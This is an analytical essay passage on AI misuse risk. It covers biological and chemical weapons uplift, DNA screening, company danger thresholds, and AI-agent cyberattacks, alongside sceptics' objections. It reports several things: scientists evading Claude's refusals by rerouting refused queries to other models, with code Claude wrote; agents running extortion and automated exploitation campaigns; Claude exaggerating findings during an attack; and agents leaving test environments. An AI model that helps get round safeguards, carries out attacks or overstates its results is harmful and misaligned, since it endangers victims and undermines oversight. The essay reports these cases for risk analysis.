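Sceptics point out that Aum had far more money, space and time than a lone attacker with a chatbot, and still failed with biological weapons. Advice alone therefore seems unlikely to be enough. Danzig and colleagues also found that the cult had difficulty delivering both its biological and its chemical weapons, a problem that better laboratory advice would not have solved.

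People who worry about AI reply that Aum had nearly everything except the right expertise. A specialist would have noticed some of its mistakes, but the cult couldn't openly recruit one. An AI that answered questions privately might have supplied that expertise. But it might also have encouraged the cult's errors, just as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes encouraged biologists' unworkable ideas.

I can't be sure which account is right from a single group, and the cult's failures had several causes.

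Danzig and colleagues reach a conclusion that fully supports neither side. They compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless pulls of the trigger are no evidence that the gun is empty.

### Why chemical weapons scale less

Aum's record suggests that a chemical attack is easier for a group like this than a biological one. It is also more limited, because a chemical harms only the people it reaches. To harm ten times as many people, an attacker needs roughly ten times as much of the chemical and a way to deliver it all. A contagious disease, however, spreads from person to person. If each infected person infected two others, one case would lead to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, though immunity and precautions would eventually slow the spread.

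How an attack scales depends on whether the weapon spreads from person to person. Toxins come from living things but aren't contagious, so attacks with them scale much as chemical attacks do.

A chemical attack could easily count as serious harm, but a catastrophe would require production and delivery on a scale that normally takes a state. AI advice may also add less than it does for biology, because chemists have known about nerve agents since the 1930s, and a chatbot can't supply the important ingredients, whose trade the Chemical Weapons Convention has restricted since 1997. National security experts also seem to consider biology the greater danger. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of these experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, in which the top concern was biology that could cause a pandemic,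 ahead of chemical attacks. In the same survey, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. Expert opinion can be wrong, however, as it was when virologists overestimated novices in the Active Site trial.

The best-known evidence about AI and chemical weapons comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues. Urbina worked for a small company whose software proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers set it to look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many new compounds.

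This showed how easily a tool for medicine can be turned towards harm. The list also included known nerve agents, which suggests that the predictions had some value. But the researchers made none of the molecules, so they didn't show that the new ones were toxic, or that anyone could produce, store or deliver them. An attacker who could do all that could already use a known agent, so the software helped most with finding new molecules, a step that had not been holding attackers back. It also wasn't a language model, and it took trained chemists to run it.

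### The sceptics' review

Peppin and colleagues wrote the most thorough sceptical review, in December 2024. Its 13 authors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, and several worked for Cohere, which sells language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. They asked whether anyone had a sound account of how AI would increase biological risk, and whether the tests of that account were any good.

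Peppin and colleagues found four studies of language models as sources of information. One did not compare the models with the internet. Two were the inconclusive RAND and OpenAI trials. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail for anyone to check it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that researchers had not connected better access to information with the later steps of an attack. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

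The review called for analysis of the whole chain, and for more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones. It warned that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible. People who cite the review to argue that there is no cause for concern tend to leave out this warning.

Later evidence weakens part of the review's case. Its conclusion about current models concerned GPT-4 and Claude 3, and novices using 2025 models outscored experts on several written tests. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These were general-purpose models, so the advice to concentrate on specialised ones now looks weaker. The figure of 30,000 people can also support the opposite conclusion, because a good adviser might increase the small number of capable people.

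The demand for whole-chain evidence is harder to answer. Nobody can ethically run a trial of a complete attack, so no evidence could satisfy a critic who insists on one. Researchers can test harmless versions of single steps and combine the results, as Active Site did for part of production. But its participants did not have to obtain their own materials or equipment, and no public trial has linked laboratory work to obtaining materials or to delivery. The review is still right that the size of the effect on the whole chain is unknown.

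### Models that design biology

Some AI models learn from the sequences and structures of biological molecules instead of from text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and other models propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. Peppin and colleagues considered these tools too unreliable to be much use to an attacker, partly because they learn patterns without capturing much physics or chemistry, and partly because good biological data are scarce and expensive. The tools have since improved. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team described using generative AI to design a synthetic virus. They also report that researchers from several universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. A design model mainly extends what an expert can attempt, because somebody still has to make and test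 the sequences it produces. A language model could let more people use these tools by writing the necessary code from a request in plain English.

### Screening DNA orders

A designed sequence has to be made into physical DNA before anyone can use it. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification, so those companies have a chance to stop dangerous orders. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, has a specialist look at any match, and checks that the customer is a genuine researcher with a good reason to want the DNA.

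A safeguard at one step can undo much of an AI's help with the others. When an AI has raised the attacker's chance of success to 80% at each of the five steps, the overall chance is 33%. If screening then stopped nine out of ten attempts to get the materials, the chance of success at that step would fall to 8% and the overall chance to about 3%, where it was before the AI helped. Screening also works the same way whichever model the attacker used, if any.

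A buyer refused by one DNA supplier may be able to order from another that doesn't screen, and screening DNA does nothing about chemical weapons. AI could also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in Science that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They had told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught most of the versions that seemed likely to work. The researchers ran their tests on computers and didn't make any of the proteins. Anthropic's pre-release checks include a test of whether its models can get past screening.

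### Scientists who used Claude

Trials and histories can't show whether people are already using AI for biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological research it considered worrying, and said it knew of no other private company that had disclosed such evidence. All five involved working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. They reached Claude through resellers, disguised connections or other workarounds.

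| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a virus, planned for a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Early plans to study how a virus adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the work on two of the weakest models |
| Work on a family of viruses at a state-linked laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Didn't block it |
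| A catalogue of animal venoms, aimed at new painkillers | Helped build the catalogue and a design tool | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with design and progress reports | Mostly let it through |

The safeguards let the last two cases through by design. Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these cases involved experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

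The first case shows how determined some users were to get around Claude's refusals. When Claude refused a question, a platform serving dozens of life scientists sent it to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which other model received the refused requests or whether it answered them.

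None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and all of the work could also serve medicine. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, pointed out that the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armies also have ordinary reasons to study diseases that could infect their troops. Koblentz thought the disguised access might indicate secrecy, but that the scientists might equally have wanted the best tools for their careers.

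Even complete records of a conversation may not reveal its purpose, since the user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic says that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were working on basic science or defence.

Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its controls to do work that could have military uses. It wrote that the cases don't show that an attack with Claude's help is close. This reading seems fair. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases also provide little evidence about what a novice working alone could do with Claude's help. These scientists already had training, and some had access to laboratories, so Claude was speeding up steps they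 would probably have completed without it.

### Where the companies draw the line

AI companies set thresholds in advance for how dangerous a model's biological and chemical abilities can be before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop a new kind of weapon without recruiting such a person.

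In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It applies the first threshold cautiously, having written of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged had not reached CB-2 either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same model under the name Fable, with stronger safeguards for biology, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos.

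OpenAI had taken a similar step over a year earlier. In July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it treated its new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. In 2024 it had rated its o1 models a limited risk, partly because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

The case for keeping Anthropic's models below CB-2 rests mostly on their weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 produced few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have reversed it. Anthropic had called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

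The threshold has also changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist from design to release. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar. A company that can reword its own limit as its models approach it needs somebody outside to check the result. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Gounder's readers that no US government policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks.

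A pass-or-fail threshold also works badly for a chain of steps, because a model can remove one obstacle after another without ever replacing a world-leading specialist. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. Companies would have to publish a judgement about each step, including delivery and buying materials, the steps with the least evidence so far.

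## Malicious software: text that computers act on

A cyberattack can take place entirely inside computers, whereas a biological attack also requires physical steps, and most of what can go wrong happens during those steps. Malicious software, or malware, is text that makes a computer do something its owner would not allow, such as copying out customer records or locking every file until somebody pays (ransomware). A language model can write this text, and a computer can run it without anyone having to agree. Malware is therefore the clearest case for the argument that an AI can do harm without acting physically.

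Code also mostly avoids the problem of tacit knowledge. A beginner may fail to grow a virus even with good instructions, but a program does the same thing whoever runs it, and a copy works as well as the original. Mistakes also waste less time than the weeks that a failed experiment may take, because a faulty program often stops within seconds and prints an error message that a model can use to correct the code.

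The attacker still has to get the malware running on the victim's computer, and it can then affect only what that computer can reach. Attackers get in by using stolen passwords, tricking somebody, or exploiting a flaw, which is a mistake in software that gives outsiders abilities its makers never meant them to have. Software companies publish fixes for flaws, so many attackers try to exploit a flaw before people install the fix.

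### Adviser, toolmaker and attacker

An AI can advise a hacker, write software for the hacker to use, or run the attack itself as an agent. The evidence for some of these is much stronger than for the rest, though people often call all three "AI hacking".

The best test of an AI adviser found that it helped attackers little. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to leading models from 2025 and asked everyone to attempt three simulated attacks. The models made no statistically significant difference to most of the results, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without them. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

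A trial of this size can easily produce a gain of 18 points by chance. If there were 40 novices in each group and about half of them succeeded, the groups would have to differ by about 22 points for the result to be statistically significant. As in the Active Site trial, a useful benefit remains possible.

A month after its trial came out, RAND published a test of an AI attacker. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models from early 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when something got stuck.

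The two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from letting the AI do the work itself. Both probably mattered. A novice who consults a chatbot can fail at understanding the answer, typing the commands or reporting what went wrong, while an agent handles all of these steps itself. Sperisen and colleagues caution that nobody was defending the simulated systems. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out.

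There are real cases of AI as the toolmaker. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes criminals with few technical skills who used Claude to write ransomware, and one operation that sold the results to others. Anthropic says this used to take years of training. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports that in May 2026 the company identified, for the first time, an attack tool that it believed a criminal had developed with AI to exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Google found the tool before the attacker could use it widely, and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

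### From extortion to an attack that ran itself

In early 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* found no evidence that a language model could complete several stages of an attack without a person. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's 2025 report described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for ways in, decided which data to take, estimated from the victims' finances how much they might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

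In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had tried to get into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making decisions at a handful of points. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed the company's claim that the campaign was unprecedented. Critics pointed out that the attackers had relied on ordinary hacking tools, that most of the break-ins had failed, and that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check. By Anthropic's own account, Claude had also exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work.

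The critics had good reason to object to the word "unprecedented", but less reason to ignore the campaign, because an agent that carries out most of a campaign badly may be much better at it a year later.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, which is usually harder. But the share of accounts that Anthropic's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

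The rise may partly reflect better detection of serious attackers, because Anthropic chose the accounts it had enough information to analyse. Anthropic also designed the scoring system. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a surprisingly small difference that doesn't depend on the scores. Security teams used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of an expert, but it no longer distinguishes experts well from less skilled attackers.

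Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an amateur who used AI agents to break into at least 14 companies. He had copied the agents onto someone else's server, and its owner found them and gave researchers the records of more than 1,000 sessions. His instructions were vague, and Claude worked out most of the details. At one point he asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education history.

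The records don't show that he made any money. An agent could find the data, but selling it or extorting its owners would have meant dealing with other people, and Claude and OpenAI's Codex raised most of their few objections at that stage. A break-in is also only the start of the harm, just as producing a pathogen is only part of an attack.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the notable cyber operations the company had disrupted, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security software recognised its malware and to rewrite the malware if it did. A group of suspected criminals took digital keys to more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic presents these cases as its most striking, so they are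 weak evidence about the average hacker.

eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that month that Google still hadn't seen an attack run from start to finish without people. Google announced the first such attack on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for newly published fixes, inferred which flaws they repaired, and attacked computers whose owners hadn't yet installed them. Google's researchers found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims, many of which were apparently French media, entertainment and education websites.

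The attacks were "fully automated" only after people had built the system, supplied it with AI models and started it. This was an ordinary kind of misuse, except that nobody had to direct the steps that followed, which was new. Google hasn't disclosed how many of the attacks succeeded (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

People intended the harm in all these cases, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents left test environments and entered other systems.

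### What fifty dollars buys

The clearest figures on cost come from a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, when a hacker set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites without supervision. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, and the AI models cost about $5,000, according to Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*.

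That is about $4 for each attempt and $50 for each success. An attack is worth making, from a criminal's point of view, if

chance of success × value of a success > cost of an attempt

If an agent's attempt costs $4 and has about a 1 in 12 chance of success, a successful break-in has to be worth only about $50 on average for the attacker to break even. If a human hacker charged $500 per attempt (an invented figure) and succeeded equally often, it would have to be worth $6,000. A small dental practice might therefore be worth attacking with an agent even if it wouldn't be worth the human hacker's fee.

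Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that hackers would attack such targets as attacks became cheaper. But the $5,000 doesn't include the hacker's time setting up the system, and a stolen file is worth $50 only if somebody will buy it.

### Counting the attacks

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security, wanted to know how much attackers really use AI. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a public tally of reported attacks since 2023. By 17 November 2026 *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 of them:

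| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out at least part of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI acted on its own in 25 of the 289 and with some human direction in another 67. In the remaining 197 it only assisted a person.

The tally counts only published reports, so it omits attacks that victims didn't disclose and attacks in which nobody noticed the use of AI. It probably misses many attacks with open-weight models, because no company sees what people ask them. It may also exaggerate the trend, because security firms started looking harder for AI once it became news, and they are more likely to write about an agent that ran an attack than about a criminal who used a chatbot to correct spelling.

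The site grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and only 57 are supported by two or more independent publishers. It also counts voice-clone fraud and fake job candidates as attacks, though in these the AI persuaded people and no computer ran malicious code. Google reported a "first" fully automated attack, while the site lists 25 in which AI acted on its own, probably because the two use different standards. Google's standard requires the AI to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

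Even with perfect records, the tally of 289 would not measure risk. Criminals carry out vastly more attacks than this without any known help from AI, and the tally can't show how many of the 289 would have happened anyway. It is good evidence that agents are carrying out more attacks, because reported cases rose from none in 2024 to dozens in 2026, too large a change for reporting trends alone to explain.

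Miessler has also counted 154 freely available programs that turn a language model into an attacking agent. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches. Most have no known criminal users, perhaps because legitimate security testers want them too.

### The dispute over the Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool.

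The security executive Ori Segal disagreed that this last detail made the hack an AI attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), he pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance. He thought the tool was the only new element and that the hackers could have taken every other step without AI.

The history of such thefts supports him. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and nobody has suggested that they needed an AI agent. A group with that record would be dangerous even without language models, so it would be a mistake to count the whole $6.3 billion as harm from AI.

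Counting none of it would be equally wrong. Companies give agents access to valuable systems because that access makes the agents useful, and an intruder who takes over an agent gets the same access. If Binance's tool let the thieves into systems they could not otherwise have reached, then AI contributed to the theft, even if the thieves used no AI of their own. Segal's point places the danger in the access companies give their own agents. Limiting what Binance's tool could reach might have helped here, while limiting what attackers' models will do would not have helped much.

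### More flaws, but few that attackers use

The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) in 2026 by 13 November. Another count put the total at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

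Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of these flaws, and VulnCheck says that share is stable. A stable share doesn't settle the matter in the defenders' favour, because the number of exploited flaws still grows with the total. At 1.4%, an increase from 48,150 flaws to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from about 670 to 1,400.

Other counts suggest a smaller rise. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a finding by Cisco Talos, the security arm of the technology company Cisco, that published flaws increased by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws increased by 37%. In October Microsoft published fixes for 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication had barely changed, at about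 200, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

However, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. One month doesn't establish a trend, but these flaws matter most because even a careful owner has no fix to install.

Most criminals were never short of software flaws to exploit. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in Newsweek that attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and in greater numbers. If he is right, another 50,000 catalogued flaws make little difference to criminals who already have more than they have time to try. They were limited by labour, which AI agents supply. The cost of carrying out a break-in is therefore probably a better measure of the danger than the number of flaws.

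### Whether attack or defence gains more

A published fix helps attackers as well as defenders, because it shows them where the flaw was. How much damage this does depends on how long the attackers take to use it. Suppose that every week half of the computers still without a fix install it. After t days, the share still exposed is

0.5^(t/7)

An attacker who needs four weeks to exploit the flaw finds 6% of the computers still exposed, while one who needs a day finds 91%. To reduce the share exposed after a day to 6%, half of the owners who still lack the fix would have to install it in each six-hour period. Few organisations can act that quickly, because they have to test a fix first in case it breaks other software.

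Real attackers are less efficient than this. After the makers of a popular programming language fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack tools appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and had probably been generated by AI. Automated attacks also tend to leave obvious traces, which gives a watchful defender a chance to stop them.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they have an advantage because they can usually read their own code and search it before they release it. In July 2026, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

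Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations search for flaws with its strongest models, and by May 2026 its public ledger listed 23,019 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck later reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software. About 4% of those 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix.

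The true figure may be better, because records can lag behind repairs. A backlog is also what we'd expect when a machine finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. People have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything, and volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on. Models can help with this work too, but the owners of the computers still have to install the fixes.

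Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. This is the best reason for long-term optimism, because attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has fixed, and defenders who search thoroughly could leave them fewer flaws to find. But programmers keep writing new code, and plenty of old equipment will never receive a fix because its maker has closed or stopped supporting it.

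Safeguards can also get in a defender's way. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face found an agent attacking it and asked a commercial model for help, but the model refused. Forlini reports that the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, to fight off the attack. Amodei has warned that open-weight models could enable widespread and devastating cyberattacks, while others argue that they help defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case supports the second view, but the agents that got into Deere ran partly on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

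DFRLab pointed out in 2024 that the code and emails a hacker wants look much like those an honest programmer or office worker wants, so a filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop many defenders.

For the next few years, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage probably depends on who is being attacked. A large technology company can search its code with AI, install fixes quickly and monitor its network overnight. A school, a small clinic or a town council often can't do any of these things, and it now faces attackers who pay $4 per attempt.

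### From stolen data to physical harm

Nearly all the damage so far has been to data and money, but cyberattacks can also give control of machines to an attacker who started with no physical control. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, whose specialists would have needed detailed knowledge of the equipment.

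Attacks on power grids show what skilled people could do before language models. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that automated much of what the first hackers had done manually.

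Both attacks could have hurt people, and a longer blackout in a Ukrainian winter certainly would have, but neither was close to a catastrophe. If an AI made such attacks ten times as easy, there would be more of them. How long each blackout lasted would depend largely on how quickly engineers could restore power and whether the attack had damaged equipment that takes months to replace.

Some attackers appear interested in using AI to attack machinery. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes a group linked to Iran that used ChatGPT in 2024 to research industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machines. OpenAI judged that the group had gained little it couldn't have got from other public tools. More recently, criminals who had used Claude to break into an energy company claimed that they could change the current in electric-car chargers at customers' homes. Anthropic reports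 the claim but doesn't say that they changed the current.

Hospitals are easier to harm, because an attacker doesn't need to understand any medical equipment. Locking the computers is enough to delay test results and send ambulances elsewhere. In 2020, ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away an ambulance, and the patient died. Prosecutors eventually concluded that she would probably have died anyway. There is stronger evidence that an attack contributed to a death in the case of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. After it was attacked in 2024, more than 10,000 appointments were postponed, and King's College Hospital later named the long wait for a blood test as one of the factors in a patient's death.

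Individual cases like these will miss most of the harm, because a doctor seldom knows whether a faster test would have saved someone. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay used hospital statistics instead. They compared patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began with similar patients at other times, and estimated that attacks killed 42 to 67 people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone whose ambulance had to go further.

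Cyberattacks have very probably killed people already, without AI and mostly unintentionally. If cheap AI agents led to ten times as many attacks of the same kind, the estimate would rise to between 420 and 670 deaths over six years, which is clearly serious harm, though far less than a pandemic would cause.

The multiplication is valid only if the attacks come one at a time, so that a hospital that has lost its computers can send its patients to one that hasn't. But agents can work on a thousand targets at once. If every hospital in a region lost its systems on the same night, ambulances would have nowhere to go, and deaths could rise much faster than the number of attacks. No government or company has reported an attack like that.

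## Objections to the argument as a whole

Some objections apply whatever the harm, so a critic could accept every result about laboratories and hospital computers and still reject the argument. The best-known come from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They expect it to bring great change, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

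### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that it differs from intelligence. A brilliant adviser without money, staff or legal authority may achieve very little, and even a good plan can fail through bad luck.

They also made a testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people work in teams with simple software. They think chance limits how well anyone can do either task, and that humans are already close to the limit.

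AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a detailed reply from a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. The group accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters in 1980 would have picked professional pundits. Researchers have since found superforecasters who do better, and ways of combining many people's forecasts that do better still. This is a good reason to doubt that humans have reached the limit, though we can't infer from it how much room for improvement is left.

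So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion looks doubtful, but nobody has refuted it. AI has beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers, but only at changing opinions and raising a few pence for charity, which is not really the kind of persuasion they meant. To settle the question, we would need to know whether AI is better than skilled people at persuading someone to make a substantial sacrifice.

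In cases of misuse, the person who asks for help may already have the power. Suppose we score a person's or group's expertise and resources out of 10, and their ability to do harm equals the lower score. A rich cult with 8 for resources and 2 for expertise has an ability of 2. If an AI raises its expertise to 7, its ability rises to 7. A loner with 1 for resources stays at 1, however good the advice is.

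Real groups can use resources to make up for missing knowledge to some extent, for example by hiring experts. Still, the example shows that good advice is most dangerous when it reaches people who have resources but don't know how to use them, as may have been true of Aum Shinrikyo. Few hackers lack the resources they need, since it took only about $5,000 to pay for the AI models that attacked more than 1,200 websites. Targets also can't rely on luck as a group when an attacker makes that many attempts, because some are likely to succeed.

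The objection is much stronger when the threat is a lone attacker who wants to make a biological weapon, or an AI acting by itself that has to get everything it needs from people. How reassuring it is overall depends on how many people have the means and the wish to do great harm but lack the knowledge, and there is no good estimate of that number.

### How quickly harm can spread

People and organisations also change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products and adopting those products. Each stage takes time, and they think adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of AI to predict how individuals will behave, such as which defendants will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution is often sensible. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis,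 a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that this mostly happened without hospitals deciding to adopt it. A criminal can be bolder than a doctor, since he answers to no regulator and may not mind if the tool sometimes does damage.

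The sceptics accept this point about criminals. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal, and agreed with the sceptics about jobs but not about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", and that the danger from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

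Given that concession, the objection does little to counter concerns about misuse. Slow adoption may even increase the danger, because a hospital could take years to improve its security with AI while a criminal takes a weekend to set up an attack. The objection is stronger against concerns about an AI with aims of its own, because such an AI would need organisations to give it responsibilities, much as it would need people to keep its power on.

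Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their thesis so that it depends less on speed. They argue that a more capable AI affects society only through a long chain of causes, which gives people many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power also lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

They point to the mixed record of earlier predictions. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, but the harmful effects of AI companions surprised most observers. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. This record should make anyone less confident that a harm will happen just because a model is capable of causing it. It should also lower confidence that harm will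 arrive slowly, since companion apps reached lonely users directly, without any organisation having to adopt them first.

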